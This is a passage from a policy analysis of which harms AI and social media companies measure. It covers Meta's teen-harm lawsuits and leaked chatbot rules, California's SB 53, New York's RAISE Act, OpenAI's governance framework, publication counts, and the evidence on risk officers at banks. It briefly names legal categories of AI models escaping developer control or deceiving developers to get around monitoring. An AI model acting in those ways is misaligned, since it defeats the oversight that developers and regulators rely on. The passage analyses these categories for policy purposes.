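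Meta's own research was important in both trials. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in each, said the findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public, according to a CNBC article quoted on Currier's copyright blog. According to the article, research that once showed a company took risks seriously could become a liability. The article also reported that Meta began to restrict its research teams after Haugen's disclosures, while OpenAI and Anthropic later invested heavily in researchers who study the effects of their models.

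According to NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026), Meta said teenagers' mental health is complex and "cannot be linked to a single app", and pointed to its parental controls and special accounts for teenagers. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that the company appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July.

A lawsuit by US school districts cites another study, a 2020 project in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others, according to documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts allege that Meta then shut the research down. People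 who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better, so the result is weaker than the word "causal" suggests. The study began before the stricter legal reviews that Sattizahn described, so those reviews probably don't explain why it ended.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion to settle claims about harm to young users. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of that depended on competitors accepting similar obligations. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The states had relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, according to the privacy group EPIC.

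The states also accused Meta of misleading families about the risks, but an executive at another company could still conclude that Meta's mistake was to do the research. A company can close the gap between what it knows and what it tells the public by learning less or by telling the public more. The lawsuits make both options more attractive, but learning less may look much easier to a company that doesn't intend to change its product.

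### A settlement that requires measurement

The settlement also shows that legal pressure can force a company to measure something. Meta must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults within a year, and meet set levels of accuracy. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents.

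These requirements set numerical targets that Meta has to meet for speed and age checks, but a quick answer may not help the person who receives it. If a girl reports a cruel comment that breaks no rule, Meta could meet the target by telling her so within an hour. None of the terms the attorney general announced caps the share of teenagers who receive unwanted sexual advances, which Instagram's 2021 survey put at 13% a week.

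Arturo Béjar, who had argued for that survey inside the company, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement needed "effectiveness obligations" and an independent measure of the harm young people experience. Such a target would be harder to write into a legal agreement, because Meta controls how quickly it answers teenagers but could reasonably object that it doesn't control everything they report in a survey.

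### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules?

Meta's lawyers also helped approve rules for its AI products. In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

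The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make false claims about a living person if it added a disclaimer. They did not allow it to give definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend".

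Some of these distinctions make more sense as protection against lawsuits than as protection for users. A disclaimer or a ban on "I recommend" may help a company defend itself, but neither helps a child. This is an inference from the rules, because Meta has not published the reviewers' comments. We also can't tell whether the lawyers discussed the passage about children and accepted it, or approved a very long document without noticing it.

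TechRadar's *Meta's AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* noted that few legal requirements then covered what chatbots could say. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a company that produces troubling material itself raises a different question from one that lets users post it, and that there were no legal answers yet. A reviewer who asked only whether Meta's chatbot rules broke a specific law might have found nothing to object to.

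Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version. Members of Congress called for hearings and new laws.

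Later disclosures suggested that people far above the reviewers were involved in the decisions. According to Reuters reporting quoted by Common Dreams, Mark Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reported on a filing in which the state made internal messages public before the New Mexico trial. The state alleged that the messages showed Zuckerberg had rejected advice from safety staff and let minors use chatbots that those staff had warned could have sexual conversations. If the allegation is true, moving the chatbot rules from lawyers to a safety team would not have been enough, because Zuckerberg had already overruled the safety staff.

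### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

New laws on frontier AI tell companies to look for certain harms before anyone sues. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI rules, gives a definition with two parts. First, a model must foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Second, the model must do at least one of the following in that incident:

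- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 set a higher threshold than California's, counting harms involving at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then replaced that text, and the final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

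The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's possible effects on matters such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, rather than by a fixed number of deaths. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess four named systemic risks and look for others.

| Rules | Size of harm | Risks named |
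|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same figures | Closely follows California |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |

SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework, define thresholds, assess their models and publish summaries of the results. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the law requires a test but sets no standard for how good it must be.

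The reporting duty covers smaller harms than the definition of catastrophic risk does. If a developer loses control of a model and even one person is injured, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

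SB 53 also makes it somewhat safer for companies to write things down. Incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. A statement made reasonably and in good faith does not break the law's ban on misleading the public. These protections don't guarantee that the underlying research will stay out of a lawsuit.

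The fine for a violation is small for companies of this size. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the invented example above, a company that would not fix its product would save $61 million by avoiding the study. A $1 million fine would hardly affect that decision, though bad publicity and regulators' attention might.

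### Harms outside the definitions

The words "single incident" exclude most harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 500 deaths in a year, each after a separate private conversation. The total would be ten times California's threshold, but each death would probably be its own incident. SB 53 does not define an incident, so a court might have to decide whether deaths caused by the same fault in a model could count as one.

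Several other kinds of harm would usually fall outside California's definition:

- **Emotional dependence.** A man who stops seeing his friends has suffered no injury of the kind the law counts, and his chatbot has done none of the listed things.
- **Sexual conversations with children.** The passages in Meta's chatbot rules would not qualify, however many children were involved.
- **Bias and discrimination.** Most other state AI laws and proposals deal with these or with decisions about consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.
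- **Job losses.** They may cost far more than $1 billion, but they are not property damage from an incident.
- **Political manipulation.** The EU Code covers this, while California's list does not.
- **Cyberattacks that a person directs throughout.** California's category requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified either. Eight people died, and a person carried out the attack.

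SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. This is reasonable for a fact in a library book, but a chatbot can make the same fact easier to use by answering follow-up questions. A compliance officer would have to decide when that help goes beyond what the exclusion covers.

A harm that falls outside these laws may still be illegal. The states sued Meta under older laws on consumer protection and children's privacy, none of which mentions 50 deaths. But those laws did not require Meta to run a yearly survey of teenagers or choose a threshold. They let the states seek money and changes after the harm had happened, and the states used whatever research Meta had done.

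### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets these new rules. According to OpenAI's announcement, its older Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
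|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, others under research | Three tiers focused on biological and chemical weapons, others under research |
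| Loss of control | Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, related risks under research | Three tiers, exploratory except for AI self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Listed, with no tiers |

The legal definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's own. An accident that killed 200 people would count under the new framework but would not be severe enough for the old one. However, OpenAI's wording is narrower than California's in one respect. Its example of a systemic risk mentions 50 deaths but not serious injuries, although the word "including" allows the company to count them.

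Lowering the death threshold has not necessarily made the tests stricter. The highest cyber tier describes the same ability as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI seems to have fitted its existing thresholds to the new categories rather than reassessing which abilities could kill 51 people.

Harmful manipulation is different because OpenAI had no threshold to reuse. The European Code requires the company to consider this risk, and the new framework lists it with the other three. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and is only beginning to work out how to assess the risk. It estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories.

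Under the framework, when OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, staff are supposed to review the tiers for every category. Manipulation has no tiers, so although the company lists it as a risk, outsiders cannot tell what finding would stop a release.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against manipulation than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, because investigators can see accounts working together, which a test of one model would not show. But monitoring can have thresholds too. For example, OpenAI could count the conversations each month that appear to belong to political influence campaigns, and decide in advance how large an increase would lead it to restrict a model.

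OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the framework and helps decide which ones are necessary. Seven offices or groups can propose a change, including the general counsel, the chief compliance officer, the Safety Advisory Group and the head of preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro gave up the job of head of preparedness two months after OpenAI published the document. The company must assess the framework at least once a year, considering factors the legal department chooses, such as changes in the law and new abilities in its models. Two boards oversee important updates, and OpenAI must publish the reasons for them within 30 days.

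When lawyers run safety work, they have a regular reason to ask why manipulation still has no test. A research department can postpone an unfinished test for years in favor of more urgent work without anyone having to explain the delay. A compliance officer can also check whether staff did what the company promised in its framework, which is useful if the promise is specific.

But lawyers also have a reason to keep the promise vague. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework and forbids misleading statements about whether it has done so. If OpenAI promised to delay any model that scored above a certain level on a manipulation test, a missed test or an early release could become a legal problem. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had broken a promise only to keep exploring the subject. No public evidence shows that this is why OpenAI left out the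 tiers, and the difficulty of designing a good test may be enough to explain it.

Without waiting for a legal requirement, OpenAI's researchers could develop a manipulation test under the Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond the law in other areas. The lawyers could then copy the test's threshold into the Frontier Governance Framework, as they appear to have done for cyberattacks.

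## What do published tests and papers show about which harms get measured?

Outsiders rarely see which harms a company measures, but they can count the tests and papers it publishes. Three groups of researchers have done this since 2024 and found that AI developers publish a fair amount about offensive output and about training models to do what people want, but very little about the workers who label their data or the users who grow attached to a chatbot. None of the groups recorded who managed the staff behind each test, so linking these gaps to a department requires extra assumptions.

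### Reports published with new models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues' *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) has the most detailed count of tests. They gathered what developers published with 186 model releases, including technical reports, blog posts and system cards, which describe a new model's tests and their results. They added 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of these and developers produced 17. In the other 20, a developer gave results for both its own models and other companies'.

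In each source they looked for evaluations of seven kinds of social impact:

- **Bias:** stereotypes and harmful associations.
- **Sensitive content:** hate speech, violence and culturally offensive material.
- **Unequal performance:** worse results for some groups, such as speakers of a less common language.
- **Environmental costs:** energy use and carbon emissions.
- **Privacy:** leaks of personal information from the training data.
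- **Financial costs:** the expense of building and running the model.
- **Data and moderation labour:** the pay and conditions of people who label data and filter harmful content.

The study did not cover biological weapons or similar security threats. It also left out effects that depend on how people use a product, such as changes in trust, so it probably would not have included a test for dependence on a chatbot.

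Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research scored the sources from 0 to 3. A developer that reported no evaluation got 0, and one that wrote only something like "We check for X" got 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method got 2, and one with enough detail for readers to understand the test got 3. Naming the hardware was enough for a 1 on the two kinds of cost. When two volunteers independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85%.

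Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64, but the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. Each release was scored on all seven subjects, with a zero for every subject the developer had ignored. An outside study entered the sample because it dealt with one of the subjects, so it had little chance of scoring zero.

Reports that accompanied a release averaged about 0.56, and two-thirds of the individual scores were zeros, meaning the developer reported nothing on that subject. Leaving out the zeros, as a rough correction, raises the average to about 1.7, still well below the outsiders' 2.64. Even when developers do report on a subject, they give less detail than outsiders do.

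### Less on bias and the environment, almost nothing on labour

Environmental reporting has declined most clearly. Its average score fell from 2.25 out of 3 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025. Average scores for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. Each quarter has so few models that one or two detailed reports can change the average a lot.

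Comparing successive models from the same company gives better evidence of a decline. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) had anything on data and moderation labour, and the researchers found no outside evaluations of it. An outsider can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but can't learn that way how many people labelled its training data, where they live or what they earn.

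### Reasons that developers gave

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025, five from for-profit companies and the others from non-profits, universities and a civil society organisation.

Some of the reasons were political. One company employee said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another called the environment a touchy subject and said companies reported nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

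Money and law also influenced which harms companies measured. The employee who had described downplaying bias said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A university researcher said that companies worry about toxic output because their models of corporate risk already include it, whereas bias is less likely to damage their reputation. This fits the finding that developers reported most consistently on sensitive content.

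Other obstacles were practical. Interviewees said new evaluations take a long time to design and some organisations lack the staff to do it. Estimating emissions requires knowing where a data centre gets its power, but one interviewee complained that some computing providers would not even reveal the centre's zip code.

Some explanations fit the counts better than others. The university researcher said there were no evaluations for bias, but outsiders had published 465 results on it. The researcher may have meant that none of the methods was good enough, a common criticism of bias tests. A lack of methods also can't explain why environmental reporting fell, because developers had done that reporting a few years earlier.

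The interviewers recruited participants through their own professional contacts and, following their interview guide, showed them the charts before asking why the trends were happening. Participants may therefore have offered plausible guesses about other companies as well as knowledge of their own.

### What companies write papers about

Research papers show what staff chose to study over several years, including work unrelated to a launch. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight subjects. They divided credit for joint work, so a paper with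 two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for the company.

Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, and universities devoted 12%. But companies' safety research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Companies' choices also had more influence on the field, because their papers on generative AI were cited an average of 78 times each, compared with 22 for universities' papers.

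Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, which were 4% and 6% of each group's papers on generative AI, including those not about safety.

The gap between companies and universities is small overall, but it varies by subject. Misinformation appeared in about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers, and medicine in about 0.6% and 1.5%. Hallucinations and other errors of fact or code appeared in 1.6% of company papers, twice the universities' share of 0.8%. Companies have a commercial reason to study these errors because a more accurate model is easier to sell.

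Persuasion, flattery and similar influences on behaviour appeared in about 0.4% of the papers in both groups. None of these papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although lawsuits had already drawn attention to both.

A keyword search can miss relevant work. A paper on loneliness would not have counted if its title and abstract used none of the chosen words, such as "addictive" or "persuasion". The researchers also left out system cards, where companies often publish tests they never turn into papers.

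Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts catastrophic future risks first. Both explanations are plausible, but a count of papers doesn't show why researchers chose their topics.

### Incentives in the 2024 picture

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at incentives more directly. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to develop AI without large-scale accidents or misuse. This criterion excluded most everyday harms, so the count shows only how the companies divided their attention among ways of preventing severe ones.

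| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Making models behave reliably in unusual situations | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Five other approaches, with one to three papers each | 11 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

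They then considered three reasons why a company might pay for each kind of research: it could improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does well on these criteria because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer and makes its answers more helpful.

Delaney and colleagues expected three neglected approaches to stay neglected without outside funding, because companies had little to gain from them. One was studying how AI systems interact. Another was building models that deliberately misbehave, so that researchers can test safety methods on them. The third was designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with a mathematical proof of how they will behave.

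They found no papers on controlling untrustworthy models, but they left the subject off this list. A company can take up a subject quickly once it has a practical need for it. By 2026 OpenAI was using automated monitors that could stop a model's actions, which is a form of such control.

### Two scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New companies and stricter questions may explain part of the fall, but the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, project summary page, 2025).

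Companies tended to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, though often without enough detail for others to repeat them. They disclosed much less about how people use the models and the effects of that use. For example, a reader can learn how a model scored on a set of dangerous questions, but not how often customers ask such questions.

The second scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. For risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while four companies failed. The grade also depends on outside testing and other practices, so it doesn't measure how many harms a company covers.

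The panel also graded companies on current harms, mostly by how their models scored on standard safety tests and how well their safeguards worked. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that this approach probably understates the harm. It listed problems that such tests don't cover, including psychosis associated with AI, the loss of independent thinking, effects on schools and environmental harm. Many of these are hard to measure or to compare across companies.

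### Which harms companies report

The next table combines these findings. For release reports, "often" means close to half or more, and "hardly ever" means under a tenth. These cutoffs are judgement calls, and the percentages include vague mentions.

| How often | Harm or cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Hate speech, violence and other sensitive content | 50% of release reports |
| Often | Financial costs | 46% of release reports |
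| Often, at the leading companies | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Covered by the companies' tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Rarely | Environmental costs | 41% of release reports, with very little detail by 2025 |
| Rarely | Unequal performance | 35% of release reports |
| Rarely | Bias | 33% of release reports |
| Rarely | Privacy | 17% of release reports |
| Hardly ever | Data and moderation labour | 8% of release reports |
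| Hardly ever | Problems in medical or financial uses | About 0.6% of company papers for each |
| Hardly ever | Misinformation | About 0.5% of company papers |
| Hardly ever | Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | About 0.4% of company papers, none on addiction or relationships |
| Hardly ever | Copyright violations | About 0.1% of company papers |

The percentages for reports and papers are not comparable, because one release report can cover all seven social impacts while a paper usually has one main subject. Even a popular subject will therefore appear in a small share of papers.

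Some entries are also out of date for particular companies. OpenAI published test results for sycophancy in August 2025 and for emotional reliance in October, both after Strauss and colleagues had finished collecting papers.

### Measuring a harm without publishing it

A company can measure a harm carefully without publishing the results. Instagram's 2021 survey of bad experiences became public only through a lawsuit, so anyone counting Meta's publications in 2022 might have concluded that the company had never asked users about such experiences.

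Companies may also publish results late. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's large model also appeared well after the models' release. A count made on launch day would have missed all of these results. Staff may have run some of the tests only after launch, and outsiders often can't tell whether the testing was late or only the publication.

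Companies may have good reasons to keep research private. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on a safeguard could help people get around it, and that publishing some safety methods also helps competitors improve their products. Companies may share results with governments instead. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

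A published test doesn't show that a company tracks the risk being tested, because staff may have run the test only once.

### Do the gaps follow reporting lines?

If a safety team's place in the company caused these gaps, they should be much smaller in work published by people outside companies. This is true for bias, on which outsiders have published hundreds of detailed results. Developers' silence on bias therefore probably reflects their own priorities, but those priorities could come from politics or the market as easily as from whom the safety team reports to.

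Outsiders have similar gaps for other harms. Universities devoted about as small a share of their papers to persuasion and flattery as companies did, and nobody outside the companies had evaluated moderation labour. The Future of Life Institute struggled to include psychosis and the effects on schools, even though it has no product to sell. Poor methods and a lack of data seem to explain at least part of these gaps.

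Team placement doesn't easily explain the trends over time either. Meta reported on bias in detail with Llama 2 in July 2023, and news that it had broken up its central Responsible AI team came that November. Losing that team may have reduced measurement at Meta, but reporting also declined at Google, which moved its responsible AI teams closer to its model builders in 2024, and at Anthropic, which isn't known to have broken up a similar team in those years. A cause that affected all three companies, such as political pressure or faster competition, is a simpler explanation.

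Companies with similar arrangements also publish very different amounts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have large safety groups that work closely with researchers, yet their average scores for social impact reporting were 1.30, 0.74 and 0.51. xAI, whose job listings place safety staff in operations and product teams, scored zero on all seven subjects. This may be because xAI publishes very little about anything, rather than because of where its safety staff sit, since it also tied for last place in the ranking by Wan and colleagues, with 14 points out of 100.

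A company's structure may affect how much research it publishes. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public research output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that it was keeping more results from competitors, and that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of the Gemini product. A laboratory that becomes responsible for a product may publish less even if its staff run as many tests as before, so some of what looks like a decline in measurement after a reorganisation could be a decline in publishing.

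### Data for a fair comparison

To test the effect of placement, researchers would need to know who managed each safety team and when that changed. Wan and colleagues already ask companies how they organise the employees who develop and deploy a model, and how they divide computing power among teams. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and five of the nine companies responded. If companies gave dated answers to such questions every year, researchers could match each test with the managers in charge when staff planned it.

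They would also need a confidential list of the tests that staff proposed, including those that managers rejected or never published. The list should also show which harms the company tracked. An outside auditor could collect this information and publish only the totals to protect trade secrets and the details of safeguards.

A company that doesn't test for emotional dependence may have checked its records and found few cases, or it may never have checked. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers limited access to records of how people use AI products, with legal protection for the companies and the researchers. Researchers could then estimate how common a harm is without relying on the company's own tests.

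Even with these data, comparing one company before and after a reorganisation could mislead. Suppose researchers choose a fixed list of 20 harms. Company A tests for 12 of them, moves its safety team from research to product, and tests for 10 a year later. Company B leaves its team where it is, but its total falls from 12 to 8 in the same year because the subject has become politically awkward. Company A lost two tests after the move, but it did better than Company B by two:

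(10 − 12) − (8 − 12) = +2

This comparison works only if both companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so researchers would want several such pairs. If moving a team had no effect, a company that moved its team would be equally likely to do better or worse than its partner, ignoring ties. With five pairs, all the results would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵), and with six pairs, about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, researchers would need at least six pairs, and more if the results were mixed.

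OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams more than six times since 2023, but those changes can't count as separate cases because they happened under the same chief executive. Some also came so close together that nobody could tell which one had affected a test.

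## Does an independent reporting line make a difference?

A safety team has an independent reporting line if the managers who set its budget, goals and promotions are not responsible for the growth or launch dates of the product it checks. Independence can be partial. A team may have its own head but get its budget from the product group, or report to directors who want the next launch as much as anyone. The best evidence on whether independence matters comes from banks and NASA, and OpenAI's troubles in 2026 provide a rough test at an AI company.

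### The argument for independence

The case for independence has five premises:

1. Safety staff sometimes find problems that would delay a product or reduce its sales.
2. The managers in charge of the product lose money, time or standing when that happens.
3. This gives them a reason to delay the finding, soften it or stop staff from looking.
4. They can do so if they control the staff's budget, promotions or access to senior executives.
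5. A manager who loses nothing by the finding will pass it on.

If all five are true, a company will hear more bad news when its safety staff report to someone outside the product group.

Past disasters support the first three premises. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on accidents such as Chernobyl and the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle. They argue that people usually knew about the dangers beforehand, but that social, political and economic factors kept organisations from acting on them. In one of their examples, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8, which then had a series of fatal accidents.

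The fifth premise is the weakest. Meta's lawyers and Facebook's public policy staff had no growth targets, yet employees said both groups discouraged research because a finding could lead to a lawsuit or a quarrel with politicians. A safety team therefore needs a manager who has neither growth targets nor anything else to lose from bad news. Such a manager may be hard to find in a company where most senior staff own shares.

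### The argument for embedding

The case for placing safety staff inside the teams that build a product has four premises:

1. Staff can recognise a risk only if they understand how the product works and what the company plans to do with it.
2. The people building the product have most of this knowledge and write down only part of it.
3. They share it more readily with teammates than with inspectors.
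4. A problem costs much less to fix if somebody finds it early.

If these premises are true, embedded staff will find more problems and get more of them fixed. The interviews with responsible-AI workers support the fourth premise especially well, since many workers complained that product teams consulted them too late to change anything.

The third premise is easier to dispute. A chief executive can order every team to open its records and meetings to safety staff, although an order can't make people mention their worries in informal conversation.

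Independence depends on who pays and promotes the safety staff, while embedding depends on where they work and what they see. The table gives an invented example of how the two could combine. Each percentage in the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Arrangement | Serious problems that staff find | Share of those that reach the top | Serious problems that reach the top |
|---|---|---|---|
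| Staff work in the product team and report to its manager | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Staff work in a separate team with its own manager | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Staff work in the product team and report to an outside manager | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The third arrangement looks by far the best, but only if product teams are as open with safety staff they don't manage as with those they do. If product teams become guarded and the safety staff find only 50% of the problems, this arrangement does no better than a separate team.

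### Risk officers at American banks

A bank's chief risk officer watches for dangers across the whole business and may have to restrain traders whose bonuses depend on taking risks. Banks are useful for this question because listed American banks publish some details of how they manage risk, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they combined six facts into an index of the strength of risk management:

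- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether the officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the sample. When a company's index was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average), its tail risk the following year was 5.4% lower in the simplest comparison and 13.2% lower when they compared each company with itself over time. Average tail risk would fall from 4.7% to about 4.4% in the first case and 4.1% in the second.

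Companies with a high index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but this result disappeared once the analysis accounted for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

This evidence does not prove that powerful risk officers made banks safer, because a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful officer and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli found a sign that such differences in caution last. The companies whose share prices fell most in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, did not strengthen their risk management more than others did afterwards. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a company that becomes more cautious after a bad year may change its lending and its risk department together. Further statistical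 tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli say it is very difficult to separate the effect of a powerful risk officer from that of a cautious culture.

The index also measures the risk officer's rank and pay and the work of the board's risk committee, but not whom the officer reports to. Having a risk officer was not enough, because every company in the sample had one by 2008.

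Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at the reporting line itself. They gathered data on 372 American banks, but only 85 of the larger ones published enough detail about it. Shares in these 85 lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After controlling for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues compared two groups with the rest:

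| Risk officer reports to | Number of banks | Difference in share returns during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The board of directors | 7 | 24 to 33 percentage points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 to 37 percentage points lower |

The ranges come from different sets of control variables. Profits showed the same pattern. The differences are very large, and the second contradicts the common view among trust and safety practitioners that reporting to the chief executive shows safety is a priority. A chief executive who wants growth may be the wrong person to receive warnings about the harm it causes.

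But the two groups contain only 13 banks. If one of the seven in the first group did 70 points better than expected for an unrelated reason, it would raise the group's average by ten points. Aebi and colleagues recorded the reporting lines in 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them. They could not rule out that some other feature of the banks explained both the reporting line and the returns, and they found no event that had changed reporting lines for reasons unrelated to risk.

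Other forms of oversight did not reliably help. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis and sometimes did worse, perhaps because those directors had pushed for higher profits beforehand. Banks with a dedicated risk committee had lower returns unless the committee met often. By the study's estimates, the committee had to meet about six or seven times a year for the bank to do as well as one without a committee, but the average committee met about four times.

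When a bank's loans fail, its shareholders lose money, so the directors who represent them have a reason to listen to the risk officer. An AI company's shareholders may lose nothing if its chatbot makes users lonelier, so a direct line to the board would help a safety team less with that kind of harm.

### What NASA learned from Columbia

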